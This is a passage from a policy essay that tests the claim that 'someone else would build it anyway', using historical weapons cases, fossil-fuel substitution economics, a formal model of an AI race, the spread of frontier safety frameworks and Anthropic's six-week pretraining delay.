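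Carlsmith thinks some people could rightly work on safety at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good. This is a more plausible use of George's argument, because an employee is more likely than a company to have a single replacement. But an employee who says somebody else would have done the job must also subtract the good that person would have done from their own contribution. Carlsmith's case therefore depends on his being unusually well suited to the work, as he says he is.

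One reader commented that Carlsmith's essay was a complete case against joining Anthropic, and another replied that Carlsmith had weighed the arguments differently. The first reader made a better objection, that Carlsmith had overlooked the option of campaigning for an international treaty. Carlsmith does discuss working outside AI companies to restrain them, but the reader was right to compare joining a company with campaigning for a treaty. George's choice looks easier than it is because his only options in the story are the job and unemployment. If he could expose the laboratory or help to ban its weapons, doing less harm there than his rival would not be enough to justify taking the job.

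Carlsmith also considers whether Anthropic should treat the race as a problem of cooperation and act as it would want every company to act. He thinks this does not require Anthropic to shut down alone, because some competitors seem determined to go ahead whatever anyone else does. That is a fair reply to those who want Anthropic to stop alone, but it is not an argument against a binding agreement that would also restrain those competitors. Carlsmith supports such restraint and says Anthropic should be ready to join the right sort of effort.

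Money makes all these judgements harder to trust. In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares in a company whose product he might have to call unsafe. He replied that the conflict of interest was real and could involve a lot of money if Anthropic ever considered dropping out of the race. He planned to take the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and family, and to keep reviewing the decision. Another Anthropic employee wrote that the value of the shares hardly affected their thinking, and a reader answered that people do not notice everything that influences them. An employee who intends to donate the proceeds is following MacAskill's advice, but will still have less to give if the company stops.

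A reader in the same discussion quoted an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, speaking only for himself, described when he would pause if he ran an AI company. If a system might be dangerous but nobody could be sure, he would ask what a pause would achieve, and whether the world would take it as a serious warning or laugh and carry on. But if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would say, "I don't want to be a part of this." He did not make that refusal depend on what rivals would do, so in that case his answer is close to Williams's.

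### What the argument has to prove

"My refusal changes nothing" is not enough by itself to justify going on. An institution can use it to answer the charge that it made things worse, but the two gunmen could say the same. "I would do it more safely" can be a good justification when the difference in safety is large and the institution actually replaces someone worse.

A company that relies on this argument must first show that if it refused, another would soon do the same work, since even a two-year delay would give everyone two more years to work on safety. It must also show that it displaces a more dangerous project or makes one safer. Being the most careful of five competitors is not enough if the other four carry on as before. Someone with access to both the company and its rival, and no stake in either, should compare them, because every competitor has a reason to think itself the careful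 one.

The company must then compare continuing to build with its best alternative, which might be to warn the public, publish its safety research, or stop building and campaign for a treaty. Even if the company is safer than every rival, the argument fails if there is evidence that one of these alternatives would lower the risk more than continuing would.

An institution could also make the argument more believable by agreeing in advance to stop, under outside inspection, when its named rivals did the same. If it refused even that, its rivals' behaviour would not be its real reason for building.

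## Was it true that someone else would have done it?

Archives sometimes show what a feared rival was doing at the time, though they can't show what would have happened if the institution had refused. The atomic bomb is the best-documented case, because American intelligence officers went to Germany to find out what the Germans were doing.

### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

Leo Szilard, the Hungarian physicist who did as much as anyone to start American work on the bomb, expected Germany to build one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. As Forge explains in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* (2007), Szilard wanted the Allies to have a bomb to deter the Nazis from using theirs.

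The fear was reasonable, but Germany never made a serious attempt. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, the Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that Germany never began a bomb programme. They cite an estimate of 10 million marks for all of Germany's wartime nuclear research, whereas the V-2 rocket cost 2 billion.

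Popp and his co-authors used the costs and timetable of the Manhattan Project to work out what Germany could have done. They concluded that enriched uranium was out of reach, and that a few plutonium bombs might have been ready in 1944, but only if Germany had started a large, coordinated project by about mid-1940, two years before the Manhattan Project formally began. They disagree with the historian Mark Walker about how hard the German scientists tried with the resources they had, but both sides accept that the Nazi state never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

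American investigators learned in late 1944 that Germany had no bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working at Los Alamos with the British team, decided he no longer had a reason to be there and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. *Rotblat Account* describes why other scientists with a social conscience stayed. Most often they were curious whether the calculations would prove right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. The replacement argument had brought many of them to Los Alamos, but none of these reasons for staying depended on Germany building a bomb.

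Rotblat's departure probably did not delay the bomb, since the laboratory had many other physicists. An American decision never to start would have mattered far more. Walker, in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much without the German threat, or the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American example. In his view, there would then have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race immediately afterwards. Someone would probably have built a bomb eventually, because physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939. But the American project brought the date forward, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American design.

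Intelligence estimates can also understate a rival's progress. The historian Vince Houghton writes that American officials and scientists thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Edward Teller and his allies wanted to answer that test with a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", which they expected to be about a thousand times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission consulted its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer. In October 1949 all eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting other nations to join in a pledge not to build it.

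The committee's report, which Herbert York quotes at length in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), addressed the replacement argument. The six wrote that if the Soviet Union wanted a Super, an American one would "not prove a deterrent", and that the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its many atomic bombs. Fermi and Rabi added that the United States could probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. The committee also thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

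Supporters of the Super found this unconvincing. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Herbert York*, York recalls the common view that "the Russians will surely do it" and that a world in which only they had it would be intolerable. The chemist Harold Urey, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), was "very unhappy" to conclude that the United States should build the bomb, but he did not think it should lose the arms race on purpose. Secrecy made the debate worse, because it was hard to judge whether the country had enough atomic bombs without knowing how many it had. According to an essay in the New York Review of Books, George Kennan, the State Department's senior adviser on the question, never knew the number.

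President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead on 31 January 1950. His advisers were right that the Soviet Union would try to build one. Soviet research had begun after the first intelligence about American work arrived in 1945. According to the historian Gennady Gorelik in *The Riddle of the Third Idea* (Scientific American), Soviet leaders took a 1948 report from their spy Klaus Fuchs as proof of an intensive American effort and set up a second team that included Andrei Sakharov. The American work actually had low priority at the time. When Britain exposed Fuchs in 1950, the news helped persuade Truman to order an all-out programme, according to Hirsch and Mathews's *The H-Bomb* (1990).

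York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later estimated what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started a crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953, which got part of its energy from fusion.

| | First American superbomb test | First Soviet superbomb test |
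|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| York's most probable alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | November 1955 |

In either alternative the world would have gone about three years longer without the weapon. York thought even the worst case would have been safe, because a country needs years to turn a successful test into a large arsenal, and the United States had more production capacity and a 500-kiloton fission bomb. He also saw a small chance that Eisenhower and Khrushchev might have agreed on a ban before either country had tested a superbomb.

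York thought the Soviet test would have come later without the American tests, which had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed. Fallout from the 1952 test may also have given them clues about how it worked. Bethe told Hirsch and Mathews that the fallout could "definitely" have helped, though Soviet veterans have denied learning anything useful from it. Gorelik thinks Sakharov probably found the decisive idea himself in 1954, but admits that the evidence is circumstantial. If Gorelik is right, the delay York estimated may be too long.

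Sakharov wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness, and would have continued anyway. That supports Truman's view of Soviet intentions. It weakens York's estimate much less, because the estimate already assumes that the Soviet Union would continue. Waiting can still gain something even if a rival will eventually build the same thing.

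### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched the first satellite. Over the next three years American intelligence predicted that the Soviets would soon have hundreds of these missiles, far more than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, admits that the estimates contributed to the crisis but mainly blames the impression made by the Soviet successes of 1957.

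The Soviet Union had developed a missile but had not built many. According to a 1964 intelligence estimate published by the State Department, the Soviets deployed their first-generation missile at only four launchers. The Americans corrected their figures in 1961 using satellite photographs. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the earlier estimates as "reasonable, although erroneous". But British analysts came closer to the truth with much the same raw intelligence, so part of the error came from American assumptions about Soviet plans.

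Meanwhile the United States built up its own forces. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, listed 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. He said that forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of these would be enough to destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. He explained that planners had to prepare for "a worst plausible case", but conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal.

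A slower American build-up around 1960 would therefore not have left the United States behind the Soviet Union. It is harder to say whether it would also have slowed the Soviet build-up that followed. The United States estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 200 launchers by the middle of 1964, and it had over a thousand by the end of the decade. The American lead was one motive for this increase, and the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis was another.

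### Biological weapons after 1969

The record of Soviet biological weapons is much worse for advocates of restraint. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the military to destroy its stocks. His advisers thought such weapons added little to the nuclear arsenal, and that giving them up would discourage other countries from acquiring them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, then secretly expanded its programme. The programme may have employed some 60,000 people at its height, and it prepared smallpox, plague and anthrax for use in war. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

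Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. American restraint had not visibly delayed it. Ken Alibek, another senior official who later defected, wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed the Americans had really stopped. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections that could have convinced them otherwise or exposed Soviet cheating.

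Nixon was probably right to renounce biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union kept developing them, as sceptics of restraint would have predicted. The Soviet programme did not replace the American one. It dated from the 1920s, and there is little reason to think it would have stayed small if the United States had kept its own. Keeping the American programme would have added to the risk of accidents and to the number of experts who knew how to make such weapons. The United States also did not need to match the Soviet programme, because it relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence.

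### Mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Biologists hoped one day to build a bacterium with the handedness of all these molecules reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such an organism might be able to infect people, animals and plants while escaping much of their immune defences. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. If it spread in the wild, it might be impossible to stop.

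One of the 38, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project. She and her co-authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders refuse to support the attempt, unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. They did not oppose making individual mirror-image molecules, which might be useful as drugs.

Adamala would have had a weak case for saying that another laboratory would build a mirror bacterium if hers did not, because she and her co-authors thought one was at least ten years away and would need heavy investment and several technical advances. A small community of researchers and funders can delay a project like that for a long time. They also acted before any company or army depended on the work, so they gave up little by stopping. Their restraint is only two years old, however, and has not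 yet been tested by a large fall in the cost of building a mirror cell.

### Oil and coal

Economists can measure substitution best in fossil fuels. A company that wants to open a mine or an oil field often says that if it does not sell the fuel, someone else will. This is usually partly true. New supply lowers the price, which leads other producers to sell less and customers to burn more. The effect on consumption depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly the quantities that people buy and sell respond to price:

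share of added supply that becomes added consumption = demand elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Both elasticities enter the formula as positive numbers. Suppose the world uses 100 million barrels of oil a day and a new field adds 1 million. If the demand elasticity is 0.3 and the supply elasticity is 0.2, the price has to fall by 2% to clear the market. Consumption then rises by 0.6%, or 600,000 barrels a day, and other producers cut their output by 0.4%, or 400,000. The new field therefore raises world consumption by 60% of its output.

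If other producers respond more strongly, with a supply elasticity of 0.6, the share falls to a third. It would be zero only if other producers replaced every lost barrel without any rise in price, or if customers bought the same amount at any price. Neither is realistic for a large project.

Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute applied this reasoning in 2014 to Keystone XL, a proposed pipeline to carry 830,000 barrels a day from Canada's oil sands. They estimated that each extra barrel produced because of the pipeline would raise world consumption by about 0.6 barrels. If none of the oil would have been produced otherwise, the pipeline could add up to 110 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. The State Department had estimated 1 to 27 million tonnes, leaving out the effect on world oil prices. Erickson and Lazarus's range started near zero, because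 the same oil might reach the market by rail without the pipeline. A full answer therefore depends on both whether the producer would find another route and whether other producers would replace the missing oil.

Courts have begun to ask for evidence that someone else would have done the same. In 2017 a US federal appeals court ruled on WildEarth Guardians' challenge to four Bureau of Land Management leases in Wyoming, which contained about 2 billion tons of coal. The bureau had assumed that refusing the leases would not change emissions, because power stations would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. The judges called this assumption irrational, since taking so much cheap coal off the market should raise the price and push some buyers towards other fuels. They left the leases in place but told the bureau to redo its analysis.

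In 2019 an Australian judge, Brian Preston, refused permission for the Rocky Hill coal mine in New South Wales because of its emissions and its effects on the landscape and local community. The company had argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from another mine, but Preston found that it had not proved this. He also made a partly moral argument, which no estimate of market elasticity could settle. An unacceptable harm, he said, does not become acceptable because a hypothetical mine elsewhere might cause the same harm.

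Other judges have accepted the argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that power stations would burn just as much coal whether or not the proposed Alpha mine went ahead.

### Would China build superintelligence anyway?

No one has measured such elasticities for AI, but the factual question is similar. If American companies held back, how much of the same work would others do, and how soon?

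If OpenAI, Google or Anthropic stopped alone, the others would probably reach any given capability within months. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and hid most of its reasoning from users. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on many tests, and published the method. The gaps between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are usually shorter than that.

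The effect of all the American companies slowing down together is less clear, since it depends mainly on China. People who believe China is racing can point to its 2017 national plan, which aims to make it the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his goal is artificial general intelligence. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal, and the company was already investing 380 billion yuan (over $50 billion) in computing and AI. The Soviet biological programme is a warning against relying on what a secretive government says in public.

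Others think China is trying to keep up with American models and put them to use. The "AI Plus" plan that China's government published in August 2025 sets targets for how widely people and industries adopt AI, but none for building superintelligence. China has also called for a world organisation to govern AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could help to bring one about. On this reading, China resembles the Soviet Union at the time of the missile gap, which could build missiles but had not yet decided to build them at full speed.

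Judging by the public evidence, China looks more like a fast follower than a government set on building superintelligence whatever others do. That evidence is a weaker guide to what China would do if it had the chance to lead. A government that puts little effort into a race it expects to lose might reasonably put in much more if its rival dropped out.

The size of the lead matters under either reading. Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible and trying very hard to negotiate an international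 slowdown. The United States would resume only if talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei also treats the lead as a limit but rejects a pause.

The American lead over China, measured while both countries are advancing, does not show how long an American halt would delay a dangerous capability. Suppose American companies would reach that capability in 12 months, and China is seven months behind. If the Americans stopped today and China kept its pace, China would reach it in 19 months, a delay of seven. But followers study the leaders' published methods, and some train their models on the answers of better ones. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. If China moved at half speed once it had nobody to copy, it would take seven months to match today's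 American models and another 24 to reach the dangerous capability. That is 31 months in total, a delay of 19.

Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth. China's best companies have made advances of their own, and they might get more money and chips if they had a chance to lead. Liang has said that DeepSeek's main problem is the American ban on exporting advanced chips to China, so the delay also depends on whether the ban stays in place.

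### How to test the claim in advance

| Case | What people believed | What they learned later | What refusing might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany was building one | It never seriously tried | No bomb in 1945, in Walker's view |
| Hydrogen bomb | The Soviet Union would build one | It was already trying | About three more years without one, by York's estimate |
| Missile gap | Hundreds of Soviet missiles were coming soon | Four launchers for the first type | A smaller American arsenal; effect on the Soviet one unclear |
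| Biological weapons | American restraint would discourage others | The Soviet programme grew | No visible delay to the Soviet programme |
| Mirror bacteria | They are at least ten years away | Too early to say | Possibly a long delay |
| Keystone XL | Refusing would barely affect emissions | Prices matter too | Up to 0.6 barrels less consumption for each barrel not produced |

Like the record of safety promises, these cases are not a random sample, so they are no basis for estimating how often replacement claims are true. There is usually no record when a scientist quietly drops an idea and nobody else takes it up, or when an engineer leaves and the employer fills the vacancy the next week. Some of the estimates also come from people who took part in the disputes, such as York, who had strong views on arms control.

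Even so, the cases suggest that the most basic evidence to look for before a decision is a named rival spending on the scale the work requires. German spending never reached that scale during the war, although the Allies could not see this. For AI, the signs would include large computing clusters, chip purchases and top researchers concentrated in one project. A company that says China will build superintelligence anyway should be able to say which project it means and when it expects that project to succeed, and its claim gets weaker if the date keeps slipping.

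When an American company holds back a model or keeps a method secret, outsiders could test how much Chinese companies depend on American work by measuring how long they take to match it. If they take no longer than usual, they could probably keep advancing without that work. If the gap grows from seven months to 15, a joint American slowdown would gain more time than the present lead suggests.

Seriously offering China a limit that both sides can inspect would test its intentions. If China refused reasonable terms, or accepted them and was caught cheating, the claim that someone else would do it anyway would be much stronger. If China accepted and inspectors confirmed that it was complying, the claim would be false for as long as the agreement held.

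Anyone who relies on the claim should decide in advance what to do if it proves wrong. The Manhattan Project had no such plan. When American investigators found that there was no German bomb, Rotblat left the project, but the work continued.

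## Does a cautious builder make a race safer or faster?

Even if a rival would build the same thing anyway, its competitors may affect how soon and how carefully it does so. Anthropic argues that its presence makes rivals more careful, while its critics reply that it makes them faster. Both could be right, and a small mathematical model helps show which effect matters more.

### A model of the race

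Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The model uses these quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's skill, drawn at random between 0 and µ. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
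- s is the safety level a team chooses, between 0 and 1. If the team wins, the chance of disaster is 1 − s.
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e.

Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose. In the first case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now ε more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or full safety if that exceeds 1.

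Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is 0.4 ahead of the runner-up. If e is 1, the runner-up thinks losing is as bad as a disaster. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up would cut its own to just under 0.2 and win, because it prefers a small chance of success to none. The highest level at which the leader is secure is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the leader can choose a level of 0.8, because the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

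Averaging over all the skill levels the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (µ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

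More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. Less obviously, information can also increase the danger. Teams take the most care when they know nothing about any team's skill. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes less care. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can undermine the trust that teams need to agree on something safer.

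If a careful newcomer joins four other teams, with e and µ both at 1 and everyone's skill known, the chance of disaster rises from 80% to 83%. But suppose the newcomer also publishes methods that let every team take precautions with less loss of speed. If each precaution slows a team by a sixth less, the effect is the same as raising µ from 1 to 1.2, and the risk falls back to 80%. If the loss of speed halves, the risk falls to 67%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic has to claim that it reduces the speed lost to safety by enough to compensate for adding a competitor.

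The model leaves out a good deal by assuming a single winner, a single round, and teams that cut precautions whenever doing so benefits them. If the runner-up in a two-team race could credibly promise never to take less care than the leader, the leader would no longer be under pressure to cut precautions and could take them in full. OpenAI's rule that its safeguards must stay more protective than a careless rival's is roughly this kind of promise, if rivals believe it.

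### The race to the top

Amodei describes a race to the top as showing that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to spread them. He distinguishes this from a sprint to finish a safe AI before someone else finishes a dangerous one. He compares the way these practices spread to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since no one has to coordinate it, and thinks people underestimate the effect for that reason.

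Publishing safety techniques is the mechanism that best fits the race model. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic says it aims to develop safety practices, reduce their cost and then "export" them. Its examples include Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, and Petri, an open-source tool for auditing models. Anthropic argues that only a frontier company can do this well, because others could only theorise about what a competitive company can afford. It says several of its methods are widely used, but gives no figures for how much rivals have adopted them or what effect this had.

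The evidence on recruitment is Amodei's own recollection that companies become interested in a practice once a few candidates cite it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Mowshowitz likes the idea but warns that people who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it is known for, so its rivals may get a false impression of what matters to recruits. Recruitment is also likely to favour practices that candidates can see from outside, which leaves out much of a company's security.

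A company can set an example and influence policy at the same time. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators get employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from later that month, "advocated similar steps across the industry". Amodei now wants Congress to make such access mandatory. A law would apply even to rivals who don't want to follow Anthropic's example, and by setting a minimum it would limit how far any team could undercut the others.

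### Did safety frameworks spread by imitation?

The best available test of these claims is the spread of frontier safety frameworks, documents in which companies set danger thresholds and matching safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs that February, although xAI's was a draft. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have one.

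| Explanation | What it predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Companies that compete most closely with Anthropic adopt first and use a similar design | OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next, with thresholds and matching safeguards |
| Government pressure | Companies publish around official deadlines | Four large companies published in the month of the Paris summit |
| Shared worry | Leaders express concern before anyone has a framework | Three chief executives signed the statement on extinction in May 2023 |

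All three predictions came true, so the dates do not show which cause was responsible. OpenAI and Google DeepMind compete with Anthropic for researchers, but their chief executives had also signed the statement on extinction. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. The worry is still widely shared. The AI Daily Brief reports that the signatories of the July 2026 letter on pacing included Meta's AI chief scientist, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Amodei.

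Anthropic's example probably led the first few frameworks to appear sooner and shaped their design. Governments had more influence on the later ones, but they asked for something close to what Anthropic had already published, so Anthropic influenced those indirectly.

Anthropic was also the first to weaken its framework. It added its footnote about competitors in October 2024. Google DeepMind added language about depending on other organisations in February 2025, and OpenAI added a clause about careless rivals in April 2025. Nobody has shown that the later two copied the footnote, and all three companies may have responded to the same commercial pressure. But if publishing the first framework is evidence that Anthropic raises its rivals' standards, adding the first of these escape clauses is equally good evidence that it can lower them. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its framework to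 make its promises to delay depend on competitors. If rivals adopt the same condition when they next revise their frameworks, that will be further evidence that Anthropic can weaken their commitments as well as strengthen them.

### How capable products speed up a race

A careful company that stays at the frontier has to keep releasing models that people want to buy. Anthropic discusses the consequences in a short section of the February *Risk Report* called "Acceleration dynamics". It lists several ways in which its models may help other developers to build powerful AI sooner:

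- Rivals can train their own models on the answers of Anthropic's, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic forbids this and tries to prevent it.
- Secrets can leak, and rivals can work out how to improve their own models by studying Anthropic's.
- Commercial success attracts investment to the whole field, and reserving computing power encourages suppliers to build more of it.

Anthropic concedes that the developers it speeds up may have weaker safeguards than its own, and it calls these factors "meaningful caveats" to its conclusions that the risks are low. The concession is significant because the low ratings cover only what Anthropic's own models might do. A company could keep that risk near zero and still make a catastrophe more likely by helping a careless rival.

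Anthropic also says that faster progress might be safer overall. Acceleration leaves less time for research, for testing safeguards and for governments to respond, but it might preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. It might also mean that advanced AI arrives before computing hardware is plentiful enough to make progress even faster, and while developers still use something like today's training methods. Anthropic considers those methods less likely than some alternatives to produce dangerous goals. It does not say which effects it thinks are larger.

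Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He thinks the first doesn't justify the second, because even Anthropic's practices are far from good enough. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company in second place can still push its rivals towards better practices, though less strongly. The case for leading therefore depends on whether the extra influence is worth the extra speed, and nobody has measured either.

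### What six weeks of delay bought

The training delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 is a rare case of a leading company slowing down alone. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation. Anthropic moved pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January because it had decided that its next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

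Researchers at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The estimate comes from the project's simulation of a feedback loop in which AI speeds up research and research produces better AI. The simulation measures progress partly in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they use evidence such as how much AI already speeds up programmers to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding.

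The result depends mainly on the assumption that research continues while the training run waits. Researchers keep using existing models in experiments and find better methods, which benefit the run that starts in January. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes the two extremes. A company that pauses might later catch up completely and lose no time, or it might resume at its old pace and end up six weeks behind after a six-week pause. A delay of two to three days from a 42-day pause is very close to complete catch-up.

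Anthropic also promised a restriction that sounds smaller but may matter more. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that, as an experiment, the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested both waiting periods in the AI Futures Project's simulation (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For comparison, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting the share of computing power companies may spend on making models more capable.

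| Measure | Estimated delay | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay, with research continuing | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait after every new model | About 2 weeks | AI that fully automates AI research |
| 14-day wait after every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence |
| 60-day wait after every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Rapid self-improvement |

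A 14-day wait can cause more than 14 days of delay because it applies to each new model in turn, whereas the training delay happens once.

The exact figures are not very reliable. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone had sped progress up by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that below 4%, and they could not say with confidence what had gone wrong. A model that ties progress more closely to the growth of computing power, such as the one in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), would predict a larger slowdown from a shortage of chips. But moving one training run leaves a company with the same chips, so six weeks of waiting probably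 still causes much less than six weeks of delay.

If Anthropic can catch up almost completely, it also gave up almost none of its technical lead, and Amodei's "very substantial" applies mainly to sales. Investors did not seem alarmed. Michael Parekh's newsletter, citing Reuters, reports that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, though one morning's trading shows little. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, but outsiders cannot currently check this.

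The delay may do more to protect one model than to slow the field. Six weeks may be long enough to strengthen security before there is a model to steal.

### Pacing or pausing

The AI Futures Project wants a pause, followed by an international agreement. Its researchers now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they do not think any company is on track to align it. Lifland thinks safety research needs many more years than the American lead over China allows, so only an agreement can provide enough time. An early pause would show China that the United States was serious and leave time to negotiate.

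Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less worth stealing. Their simplest proposal is to make companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers. Later rules could require companies to do AI research only with models that are, say, nine months old, or to keep existential risk below a set limit, such as 1% a month, which would still add up to about 11% a year. In AI Futures Project's longer plan, *AI 2040*, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public.

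Amodei answers that a pause is infeasible. He also considers it undesirable because of authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely. In his September essay, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that neither his 14-day wait nor the 60-day version would gain that much time. His wider plan includes government limits on the pace of progress, which could gain more, but he has not said how strict they should be. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares him to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85 when he ought to stop.

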